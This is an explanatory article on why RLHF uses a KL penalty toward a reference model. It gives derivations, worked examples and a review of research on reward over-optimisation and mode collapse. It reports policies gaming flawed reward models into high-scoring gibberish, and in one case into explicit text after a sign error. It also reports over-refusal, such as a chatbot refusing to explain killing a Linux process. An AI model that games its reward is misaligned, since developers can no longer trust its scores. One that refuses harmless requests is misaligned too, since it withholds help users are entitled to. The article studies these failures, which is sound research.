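# Why preference fine-tuning keeps a language model close to its starting distribution

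## Preference fine-tuning, the reference model and the argument for staying close

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training that makes the responses people prefer more probable and the responses they reject less probable. Developers use it to make answers more helpful, settle their tone, and have the model decline dangerous requests. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model trained on people's comparisons scores each response, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to raise its scores. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most RLHF implementations as of 2026 also subtract a penalty from the score. This penalty grows as the language model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy, usually of the model from which training began.

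The usual reason for the penalty is that the score measures quality imperfectly. An unconstrained optimiser will find worthless responses that score well, and in the early experiments many of those responses were barely language. This argument combines several claims about the starting model, the score and the penalty, and some have much better evidence than others.

### From next-token prediction to a score

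A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, and here the policy is the language model being trained.

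Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of text. The model learns grammar, facts and most of its skill this way, but it continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a pretrained Llama model, which names George W. Bush and then continues with executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops. The first step towards that behaviour is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same next-token training to example prompts with good responses.

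People use "base model" for either the pretrained model or the instruction-tuned model from which preference training starts. The reference model is the frozen model from which the penalty measures distance. Lambert notes that it is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how they trained OpenAI's InstructGPT, using a sequence of steps that became standard. They used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for collecting rankings of responses, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Current recipes are larger and go through many more rounds,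 but they have recognisably the same parts.

The rankings go into a reward model, which turns a prompt x and a response y into a single score, r(x, y). The developer usually takes the instruction-tuned model, adds a small layer that outputs one number, and fits it on an assumption named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry: the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. In one line, the loss on each pair is

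loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. When the chosen response scores two points higher, the predicted preference is 88% and the loss is 0.13. Adding a constant to every score changes neither value, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to increase the reward model's score. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely. Because nobody supplies example answers at this stage, the policy can improve on anything in the instruction data, but it can also produce text unlike anything a labeller has judged.

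### KL divergence and the penalised reward

The standard measure of how far the policy has wandered is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a response that the policy has written, subtract its log probability under the reference model from its log probability under the policy, and average over many such responses:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = average of ( log policy(y|x) − log reference(y|x) ), with y drawn from the policy.

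The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Researchers often call it a distance, although swapping the two models changes its value.

The log of a product is the sum of the logs, so a training program can do the calculation one token at a time. Suppose a user asks how to stop a frozen program on Linux, and the policy generates "Use the kill command". The sum below uses invented probabilities.

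| Token | Policy | Reference | Log ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| the | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| kill | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| command | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.12 |
| Whole response | 0.216 | 0.0405 | 1.67 |

The response is 5.3 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and the natural log of 5.3 is the same 1.67. This log ratio can be negative for a single token or a whole response, but its average over everything the policy might write can't be. That average is the divergence, and 1.67 is a single-sample estimate of it. Training averages such samples over a batch.

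Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote the penalised reward in the form that later work took over:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − beta × log( policy(y|x) / reference(y|x) ).

If the reward model gives the earlier answer a score of 1.5 and beta is 0.1, the penalised reward is 1.5 − 0.17, or 1.33. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which limits how much the optimiser can raise the score. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to have a variance of 1 over the reference model's responses. They set beta to 0.1 for news summaries, so each nat of divergence had to raise the reward by a tenth of a standard deviation to offset the penalty.

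The same beta sometimes produced very different divergences in runs that differed only in their random seed. Some experiments therefore used a fixed target for the divergence, and a controller adjusted beta by up to 2% a step until the policy reached it. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive continuations of a story and 10 nats for cheerful ones. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is about 0.4 nats a token, which means that the policy typically gave each token it wrote about one and a half times the probability that the reference model gave it.

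*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) splits the penalty into two parts. The first adds beta times the log of the reference model's probability to the reward, which favours responses that are likely under the reference model and therefore tend to be fluent. The second subtracts beta times the log of the policy's own probability, which favours responses the policy seldom gives and so rewards variety.

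The divergence is averaged over the policy's own responses, so the penalty depends mainly on what the policy writes and much less on what it has stopped writing. If a policy always gives the same response, and the reference model gave that response one time in ten, the divergence is 2.3 nats. If the reference model gave it one time in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats. Both policies have lost all variety, but the penalty on the first is fairly small.

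### Origins of KL control in language generation

The idea came to text generation through work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took it from control theory, where KL control means maximising a reward while limiting how far the policy moves from a prior one. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, froze a copy, and then trained the network further on a reward that encoded rules of melody, such as staying in key, playing motifs and not repeating a note too often. They used the frozen copy as the prior policy because hand-made rewards "cannot be fully trusted". Earlier work had used the pretrained network only as a starting point and let reinforcement learning overwrite it.

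Training on the rules alone lowered the average log probability of a note under the frozen copy to −3.65. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.026, which is what choosing at random from the 38 possible actions at each step would give. The versions with access to the frozen copy stayed well above that level over three million training steps, and listeners rated their melodies more pleasing than those of the original network.

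Even there, closeness had no simple relation to quality. In the original network's output, 63% of notes fell in excessively repeated stretches, and training on the rules reduced this to almost zero. Of the three versions, the one that stayed closest to the frozen copy produced the least pleasing melodies.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) came closer to current practice with the dialogue experiments in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained chatbots on 14,232 recorded exchanges, with rewards for asking questions and for signs of enjoyment such as positive sentiment and long conversations. The bots could not try out new responses during training, so an overestimate of a response's value went uncorrected. Without KL control, a bot asked a question every turn and filled every turn to the 30-token limit with phrases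 such as "where did you say to me?". With KL control, the bots wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. People who chatted with the bots rated the first one's fluency at 2.4 out of 7 and the KL-controlled bots' fluency between 3.2 and 3.7.

According to a footnote in the same work, users reacted more positively to the KL-controlled bots than to the pretrained model itself, but did not rate their quality any higher. KL control had kept training from ruining the model without clearly improving it. Jaques and colleagues attributed the shortfall to rewards that did not cover everything that makes a conversation good.

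Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and replaced the hand-made reward with one learned from human comparisons. They gave three reasons for the penalty: it preserves variety, it keeps the policy within the range where the reward is valid, and it keeps the text coherent and on topic when labellers judge only style. Their reference was a language model without instruction tuning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured the divergence from a supervised fine-tuned model instead, and gave the first two of those reasons. InstructGPT also used a supervised model as its reference. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes InstructGPT's penalty as applying at each token and as meant to limit over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher reward-model score still means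 higher quality.

### Three failures that often pass for one

Gibberish, repetition and blanket refusal are separate failures, though accounts of preference fine-tuning without a penalty tend to mention them together. A measure that detects one can miss the others.

Text is incoherent if it does not read as language, or if it strings together phrases no competent writer would produce. Researchers measure incoherence by the probability of the policy's responses under the reference model, or by perplexity, which is the same information on another scale. This measure is rough because a good but unusual sentence also has low probability, and a dull phrase that the reference model tends to repeat can have high probability.

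A policy collapses when it concentrates its probability on one or a few responses, each of which may be excellent. The measure is entropy, the average negative log probability that the policy assigns to its own responses. Entropy is 2.3 nats for an even choice among ten responses and zero for a policy that always gives the same one. Counting repetitions across samples is a cruder check. Repetition within a single response is a different fault, better counted with incoherence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that collapse does not need a faulty reward. If the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one response were the best, the policy with the highest expected reward would give that response every time. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a related problem in reasoning models, entropy collapse, in which the output distribution narrows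 early and rapidly. Even a very small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.0001, helped to counter it.

The chatbots of 2019 show that a model can become incoherent without collapsing. One of the methods without a KL penalty scored 1.9 out of 7 for fluency, the lowest in the comparison, but its diversity score of 3.1 was among the higher ones because its utterances were close to random.

Over-refusal is declining a request that a careful person would answer. In Lambert's example, from the chatbots of 2023, a user asks how to kill a Linux process, and the model replies that it cannot advise on harming Linux processes "or any other living being". The reply is grammatical, and a model that gives such replies only to some prompts need not have low entropy overall. Developers can detect over-refusal by giving the model harmless prompts, preferably ones with alarming words in them, and counting the refusals.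 Lambert attributes the failure mainly to the developers' guidelines for their training data and to deployment settings such as the system prompt, and thinks it inaccurate to blame the training method. If he is right, a penalty on distance from the reference model may have little to do with refusals.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for the penalty runs as follows.

1. The reference model's responses are mostly coherent and useful.
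2. The reward is reliable only on responses like those in the reward model's training data.
3. Training without a constraint takes the policy out of that region.
4. A KL penalty prevents this.
5. What the penalty costs in harmlessness is worth paying.

Premise 1 depends on the choice of reference model. Ziegler and colleagues checked summaries of 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles. The untuned model made only statements supported by the source in 6 of the post summaries and 6 of the article summaries. Supervised fine-tuning raised these counts to 8 and 19. Those models were small by present standards, and the premise is much easier to accept for a current instruction-tuned model, but its truth still depends on the particular reference model and prompts.

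Premise 2 is a statistical point. The first reward models were trained on responses written by the reference model, but by the end of the policy's training they were scoring responses from a policy that wrote differently. Even for the reference model's responses, the human labels were noisy. When Ziegler and his co-authors chose the best of four responses, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

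Keeping the policy close to its starting point is one remedy for the mismatch. Another is to collect fresh comparisons on the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model, which Ziegler and colleagues found important for summaries and unnecessary for style. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares the two approaches on a summarisation task, using a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. Tuning beta raised the gold score, but correcting the reward model as the policy moved raised it further. The experiment used a one-billion-parameter model and a single random seed, so it only suggests that premise 2 favours closeness most strongly when nobody updates the reward model, a condition the argument usually leaves unstated.

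The melody network's drift to near-random notes supports premise 3, as does the imbalance in Ziegler's training. The policies generated two million responses, scored by reward models trained on at most 60,000 human labels, which gave the policies many chances to find the reward models' errors. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty entirely, the text became incoherent. How far a policy moves must depend on what the reward favours and how long training lasts, so premise 3 is an empirical claim that could hold for one reward and fail for another.

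Premise 4 claims that a strong enough penalty keeps text fluent and also keeps the reward trustworthy. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain. In a second experiment, Jaques and colleagues had their network write chemical formulas for drug-like molecules. The tuned network produced more valid molecules than the original, but they were also simpler and contained more carbon, partly because carbon was already highly likely under the frozen copy. An overall rating of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42, even though the tuned network scored well on the reward and stayed close to the reference model.

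An accident in Ziegler's project shows the same gap. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, but a second reversal left the penalty still pulling the policy towards natural language. The policy therefore kept writing readable text while being trained to produce whatever labellers disliked most. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt. The team was asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

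Premise 5 is a judgement about a trade-off. The penalty applies to every departure from the reference model, including desirable ones, so if the reference model answers some dangerous requests, training the new model not to also increases the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT, which was trained with the penalty, gave about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of bias. These results don't show how much more the model would have improved with a smaller beta, or how much coherence it would have lost.

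## What the penalty does to the distribution of responses

For any reward and any beta, a short calculation gives the exact policy that earns the highest penalised reward. We can therefore use mathematics alone to test premise 4, that a KL penalty keeps the policy where the reward is reliable. Training usually stops short of this optimum but pushes the policy towards it, so the optimum shows which responses would become more or less common under a given penalty.

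### Deriving the optimal policy

Fix one prompt, so that policy(y), reference(y) and r(y) depend only on the response y. The average penalised reward is

J = sum over y of policy(y) × [ r(y) − beta × log( policy(y) / reference(y) ) ].

Now define a target distribution. Multiply each response's reference probability by the exponential of its score divided by beta, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

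target(y) = reference(y) × exp( r(y) / beta ) / Z, where Z = sum over y of reference(y) × exp( r(y) / beta ).

Taking logs and rearranging gives the score in terms of the target, an identity from which direct preference optimisation (DPO) also starts:

r(y) = beta × log( target(y) / reference(y) ) + beta × log Z.

Put this expression for r(y) into J. The reference terms cancel, and what remains is

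J = beta × log Z − beta × KL( policy ‖ target ).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when the policy equals the target, so the target is the only policy that maximises J. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to the target. The divergence in the penalty compares the policy with the reference model instead. Both divergences average over the policy's own responses, a direction researchers call the reverse KL.

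Lambert calls the target the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training. A large beta barely changes the reference distribution, while a small beta concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses.

If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the target does too, however high its score. Language models give nearly every token at least a tiny probability, so true zeros are rare, but an unlikely response still needs a higher score to compensate. If a response is k times less likely than another under the reference model, its score must be higher by beta × log k for the target to give both the same probability. At a beta of 0.1, a response that is a million times less likely needs a score about 1.4 points higher.

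The score and beta enter the formula only as a ratio, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta. A beta of 0.1 is therefore comparable between two projects only if their scores are on the same scale. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the distribution, because it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor.

### A sensitive question with three possible responses

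Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. The reference model gives a correct and helpful answer with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1. It could also produce a certain string of gibberish with probability e^−60, roughly the probability of a 20-token string in which each token has probability 1/20. A reward model trained for harmlessness has learned to favour refusals and makes a large error on the gibberish, so it scores the answer 0, the refusal 2 and the gibberish 10. All these numbers are invented.

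At a beta of 1, the helpful answer keeps its weight of 0.9, the refusal gets 0.1 × e^2, or 0.74, and the gibberish gets e^−60 × e^10, or e^−50. Dividing by the total of 1.64 gives 55% for the helpful answer and 45% for the refusal. The same calculation at smaller betas gives the rest of the table.

| Beta | Helpful answer | Refusal | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 10% | about 10^−26 |
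| 1 | 55% | 45% | about 10^−22 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 86% | about 10^−18 |
| 0.2 | 0.04% | 99.96% | about 2 in 100 million |
| 0.15 | 0.001% | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.13 | almost 0 | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% |

At a beta of 1, the optimum is a 55–45 mixture, with an average penalised reward of 0.49. Both extremes do worse. A policy that copies the reference model averages 0.2, all of it from the occasional refusal. A policy that always refuses scores 2 but incurs a divergence penalty of 2.3, leaving −0.3.

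Refusal becomes more likely than the helpful answer when beta falls below 0.91, and gibberish becomes more likely than refusal below about 0.139. In the wide range between those values, the penalty almost entirely prevents gibberish, but the policy still refuses a harmless question most of the time. A developer who lowered beta until the text became gibberish, then raised it a little for safety, would end up in that range.

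The penalty treats the two failures so differently because the only property of a response that affects it is how improbable the response is under the reference model. Always refusing gives a divergence of 2.3 nats, and always writing the gibberish gives 60. If such sensitive questions make up one prompt in fifty, and the policy stays the same on all the others, a switch to blanket refusal raises the average divergence by less than 0.05 nats. Practitioners watch the divergence during training, and Lambert notes that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, but a rise this small would not alarm them.

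Keeping refusals below 15% in this example would take a much larger beta, above 4.3. But the penalty works the same way whether the two-point lead is mistaken, as it is here, or correct. If the reference model gave a clearly better answer 10% of the time, and the reward model rightly scored it two points higher, the same beta would hold that answer below 15% too.

In reality, a helpful answer has thousands of wordings, each very improbable. The calculation still holds if all the wordings of one kind score the same, because their probabilities add up. Gibberish can also take many forms, which weakens the protection against it. If the reward model made the same error on a million equally improbable strings, gibberish would overtake refusal at a beta of 0.18 instead of 0.139. Larger errors would weaken the protection further. At a beta of 0.5, the single gibberish string would need a score of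 about 31 to match the refusal. Whether a reward model ever makes an error that large depends on how heavy-tailed its errors are.

The protection also depends on the direction of the divergence. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the optimum for a penalty that averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. In the paracetamol example, this optimum gives the gibberish 90% of the probability at a beta of 1, and beta has to exceed about 9.8 to exclude it. This penalty grows when the policy gives low probability to responses that are common under the reference model, but it hardly depends on what the policy writes instead. The policy that is 90% gibberish would have a divergence of only 2.3 nats on this measure, against more than 50 on the usual one.

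### With a perfect reward, the unpenalised optimum is still one response

Suppose the developers fix the reward so that it ranks every response exactly as a well-informed judge would. Suppose also that the helpful answer has two versions. The reference model gives a short version with probability 0.6 and a longer version, which explains more, with probability 0.3. The reward is 2 for the short version, 1.9 for the longer one, 0 for the refusal and −10 for the gibberish.

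Without a penalty, the best policy gives the short answer every time, whether that answer's score is higher by 0.1 or by 0.001. The expected reward is the average of the scores weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it is highest when all the probability is on the highest-scoring answer. If the two answers tie exactly, every split between them gives the same expected reward.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, by Korbak, Perez and Buckley, points out that the collapse to a single response isn't caused by a failure to explore alternatives either. Even if the policy tried every possible response equally often during training and learned all the scores, the optimum would still be a single response.

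It is less clear whether this collapse is a defect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that someone who asks for a translation or a summary may want only the best one, but they give two reasons for keeping a full distribution even then. First, a large model's probabilities can indicate fairly well how likely an answer is to be right, and a collapsed policy loses that information. Second, several methods improve answers by comparing many samples, for instance by taking the most common final answer to a question, and they need the samples to differ.

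### The Bayesian reading and Christiano's objection

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that the penalty is more than a fix added to reinforcement learning, because the target has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result to give a posterior probability. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/beta) is the likelihood, and Z is the rescaling constant. The evidence is the supposition that the response is good, as judged by the reward.

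In the original paracetamol example, the prior odds of refusal against help are 1 to 9. At a beta of 1, a two-point lead for refusal multiplies those odds by e^2, or 7.4, so the posterior odds are 7.4 to 9, which is the 45% in the table. At this beta, the factor equals the odds that judges prefer the refusal, because a two-point lead means a preference of 7.4 to 1 under the Bradley–Terry assumption.

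Halving beta squares the factor, just as a second, independent piece of equally strong evidence would. A beta of 0.2 counts the evidence five times. If the reward model is wrong about a response, the same mistake is counted five times and the posterior becomes badly overconfident. The same applies to the gibberish, but its prior probability is far lower. Its eight-point lead over refusal has to be counted a little more than seven times to outweigh the prior odds.

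On this reading, training approximates a target distribution that the network may be unable to reproduce exactly. The optimiser looks for the parameters that bring the model as close to the target as possible, a procedure statisticians call variational inference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley think the main practical benefit of this view is that it separates choosing a target from reaching it, since either can go wrong while the other goes well. For example, the blanket refusals at a beta of 0.2 are a fault in the target, so a better optimiser would produce them more reliably.

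The separation also allows other ways of getting the same distribution, such as sampling from the reference model and discarding unacceptable responses, which requires no training. If the only requirement is that a chatbot never swears, the target is the reference distribution with every response containing a swear word removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. The remaining responses keep their relative probabilities, so the chatbot loses no fluency or variety elsewhere.

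Korbak, Perez and Buckley draw a conclusion from this that goes further than the algebra. They argue that reinforcement learning without a divergence term degenerates, while generative distributional control, which matches a target distribution without reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of RLHF. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. The comparison supports the idea that a good target needs the reference model in it, but it doesn't show that this particular posterior is the distribution anyone should want. They acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing beta, which determines whether the policy in the example answers the question or refuses it.

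Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, objected when a version of the argument appeared online. He thought developers should often aim for a policy with no randomness, because the best action given a model's beliefs isn't random. Where variety matters, he thought the reward should include it. Someone who wants ten different story ideas can reward the set of ten for its variety. Someone who will try several solutions to a problem can reward each attempt for working where the earlier ones failed. Repeating a failed answer then scores badly, so maximising this reward discourages repetition. Staying close to the distribution of web text seemed to him a roundabout way to get these results, and more of a hack than a principle.

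The objection points to an assumption in the proof of collapse, which is that the reward scores one response at a time. Expressing a preference for variety among responses requires a reward that scores sets of them. Such a reward is harder to build, as Christiano accepted, and the labels used to train most reward models compare single responses.

Christiano instead saw the penalty as useful because it keeps the policy exploring and slows it down enough for the reward model to keep up. On this view, which is premise 2 again, staying close to the starting distribution is a temporary measure that becomes less valuable as the reward improves. A defender of the Bayesian reading can answer that the reward for difficult tasks may never become good enough to trust alone. A good Bayesian with a fallible reward model and a prior drawn from an enormous amount of human writing would use both.

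Much of the disagreement depends on what the model is for. A system that makes decisions should normally give the single best response to each situation, and closeness to the original distribution is useful only as a means to that end. If the system is meant to represent what people know and how they reason, the distribution has some value of its own. Christiano's position is stronger when the reward is perfect and only one answer is requested. The case for the prior rests mostly on rewards being imperfect, so it depends on how well the penalty limits the effects of their errors.

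### When the penalised optimum also collapses

Korbak, Perez and Buckley also claim that the penalty explains how RLHF keeps the original model's fluency and diversity. Whether the penalty preserves diversity depends heavily on beta. Under the repaired reward, the short answer scores 2 and the long one 1.9. At a beta of 1, the target distribution gives them 68% and 31%, close to where they started. At 0.1, they get 84% and 16%. At 0.01, the long answer appears about once in 44,000 responses, although a perfect judge considers it almost as good as the short one.

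GX-Chen and colleagues made this point in general form. Dividing the target probability of one response by that of another removes Z, and the log of the ratio is

log( target(a) / target(b) ) = log( reference(a) / reference(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / beta.

They call a target multimodal if it gives every high-reward response a high probability, and the formula shows when this fails. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a beta of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. With a weak penalty and even slightly different rewards, the optimum is in effect a single response, which a perfect optimiser with unlimited computing power would find.

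The other condition applies when the rewards are equal. In training on mathematics problems, for example, a correct answer typically earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. The second term of the formula is then zero for any two correct answers, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model. If the reference model produced one correct solution a thousand times as often as another, the optimum does too, at every value of beta.

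If one of two responses has a higher reward but a lower reference probability, exactly one value of beta makes them equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with two good regions, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1 but a reference probability about seven times lower. By the formula, the regions are equally likely at a beta of 0.132. In the simulation, the more likely region changed between betas of 0.15 and 0.10. The thresholds of 0.91 and 0.139 in the paracetamol example come from the same formula.

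*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the penalised optimum, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The mathematics agrees with that of GX-Chen and colleagues, but the conclusion is too strong for practical purposes. At a beta of 0.2, the policy in the paracetamol example meets the theorem's condition but gives the helpful answer only about once in 2,400 attempts.

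The reverse KL divergence has a reputation for "mode seeking", or settling on one peak of a distribution with several. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this reputation comes from cases where the fitted distribution is too simple to match its target. For example, a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks must either settle on one or straddle both, and the direction of the divergence determines which. A flexible model can reproduce both peaks, and minimizing the divergence in either direction then gives the same distribution. Large language models are flexible, so on this account collapse depends more on the shape of the target than on the direction of the divergence, which researchers often use to explain it.

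Their experiment on a real language model produced more collapse than the formula predicts. They prompted Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either number equally as long as the format was right. With equal rewards, the optimum should preserve the model's original ratio of ones to twos. Yet across several betas and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up producing a single number. In most runs this was 1, which was already the more likely answer before this training. The formula does not account for this shift, so something in the training process must have added to the collapse.

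*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward pushes the policy towards a single outcome. The KL penalty counteracts this pressure but does not remove it, so developers must tune beta carefully to balance the two. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy currently gives that outcome. This gives more weight to good outcomes that the policy rarely produces, and the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards. A KL penalty can still keep the policy near a reference model, but it is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

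GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward in another way. They set a reward threshold for good responses and find the one that is most probable under the reference model. Every other good response gets a bonus that exactly offsets how much less probable it is under that model. In the repaired example, with a threshold of 1.9, both helpful answers would count as good and the optimum would give each of them half the probability. In the experiment with ones and twos, many of the runs using this method produced both numbers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on real user prompts and had a separate reward model score the results. The average score was 1.17 before training, 1.28 and 1.32 after training with two standard algorithms, and 1.45 after training with the bonus and the usual kind of penalty. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose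 slightly with the bonus and fell slightly without it.

The bonus has a drawback that these experiments were not designed to reveal. It cancels the reference model's influence on every response that passes the threshold, including those that pass because of an error in the reward. With the original, flawed reward and a threshold of 2, refusal and gibberish both pass. The bonus offsets the gibberish's low probability under the reference model, so the optimal policy gives the two equal probability at every beta. In practice, a policy might never produce the gibberish and so never receive the bonus for it. Still, the reference model can filter out a faulty reward's mistakes only if it influences which high-scoring responses the policy produces.

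### Preference collapse

The work discussed so far concerns the loss of variety among good responses. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement among people. Suppose that 51% of labellers prefer one response and 49% prefer another. An accurate reward model scores the first 0.04 higher, and a policy trained without a penalty gives that response every time, so the preferences of nearly half the labellers have no effect on the result.

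If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, a policy trained with the penalty matches that split only if beta is 1 and the reference model finds the two responses equally likely. If beta is 1 but the reference model favours the second response by 9 to 1, the policy gives the majority's preferred response only about 10% of the time. If the reference model is neutral but beta is 0.01, the policy gives that response 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the policy almost never gives the response the minority prefers. This can happen even with a perfect reward, because the skew comes from the reference model. Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the policy that training is meant to reach is itself biased.

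To see how often a reference model strongly favors one response over another, researchers generated pairs of responses to the same prompts and compared the two probabilities in each pair. With both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's preference was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. The researchers suspect that differences in length cause this. At an average probability of one half per token, a 30-token answer is about a million times less likely than a 10-token one.

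The finding is less worrying if length explains it. Any exact long answer is improbable partly because the same opinion can be worded in so many other long ways, and the policy can express a minority view often without ever repeating a particular sentence. The comparison of pairs shows that the reference model strongly favors some strings over others, but it is much weaker evidence that the model favors some opinions over others.

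Matching the labellers' proportions is also a debatable goal. It makes sense for a restaurant chain that wants to know how many customers would order a vegan dish, one of Xiao and colleagues' examples. But if 30% of labellers preferred a refusal for the question about paracetamol, few people would conclude that the model should refuse 30% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues first tried removing the reference model from the objective and rewarding entropy alone, which in theory matches the labellers' preferences exactly. The result is among the more direct evidence for premise 4. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity, which is higher for less natural text, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty, and the model no longer wrote readable sentences. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible strings. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about e^216 different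 strings of 20 tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. If only one string made sense and the rest were equally bad, the sensible one would need a reward more than 200 points higher than the others to appear half the time. Entropy alone therefore preserves variety among mostly meaningless strings, and the reference model's probabilities restrict that variety to language.

The damage was much smaller on Llama-2-7B, where perplexity rose from 5.5 to 7.2. This may be because training starts from a fluent model and stops long before it reaches the disastrous optimum.

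Their second version brought the reference model back as a filter. Responses above a set probability under the reference model get only the entropy term, and those below it get the ordinary KL penalty. This made the text natural again. The gap between the policy's preferences and the reward model's, measured as a KL divergence, was 29% smaller than with standard RLHF on Llama-2-7B and 41% smaller on OPT-1.3B. The reference model now serves only to separate language from gibberish and doesn't affect the choice among responses that pass the filter. The filter would block the gibberish in the paracetamol example, but the refusal would pass easily.

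## What happens to the text as the model moves away from the reference

The gibberish and its score in the paracetamol example were invented, but in 2019 Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, and it produced gibberish with a very high score.

### Training for cheerfulness without a penalty

In this test, a small sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the human judges. The policy continued excerpts from books, and its reward was the classifier's log odds that the result was positive. After training, its average reward was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

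The policy continued three different excerpts with the same text, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The excerpts had little in common: one described a woman's love for a man, another had a character rolling her eyes at someone's outfit, and the third asked whether a man might not have been on an aircraft that exploded. A second attempt at each excerpt produced the same text again. The output was both incoherent and repetitive, so a lack of variety might have seemed to be the underlying problem.

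Ziegler and colleagues therefore tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. They set a target of 30 nats, equivalent to choosing evenly among about ten trillion continuations. The policy's samples now differed from one another but were no more readable. They shuffled phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly" with the name Liam and the word fragment "prisingly", and they also scored about +8.0.

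The entropy bonus supplied only the part of the KL penalty that rewards variety. Without the part that favors text likely under the reference model, most of the variety was meaningless, as in Xiao and colleagues' entropy-only training of OPT-1.3B.

The result supports premise 3, that training without a constraint takes the policy out of the region where the reward is reliable. But this reward was unusually easy to exploit, because training a classifier to tell happy customers from unhappy ones does little to teach it the difference between a sentence and a string of cheerful words.

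With the penalty on, the policy's reward gradually rose and its text became less natural as Ziegler and colleagues let it move further from the reference. They also estimated the best possible reward at each distance by reweighting many samples from the reference model. After two million continuations, the policy was still well short of that optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap. A beta that looks safe in a short run may therefore look worse in a long one, because the policy has had longer to approach its target.

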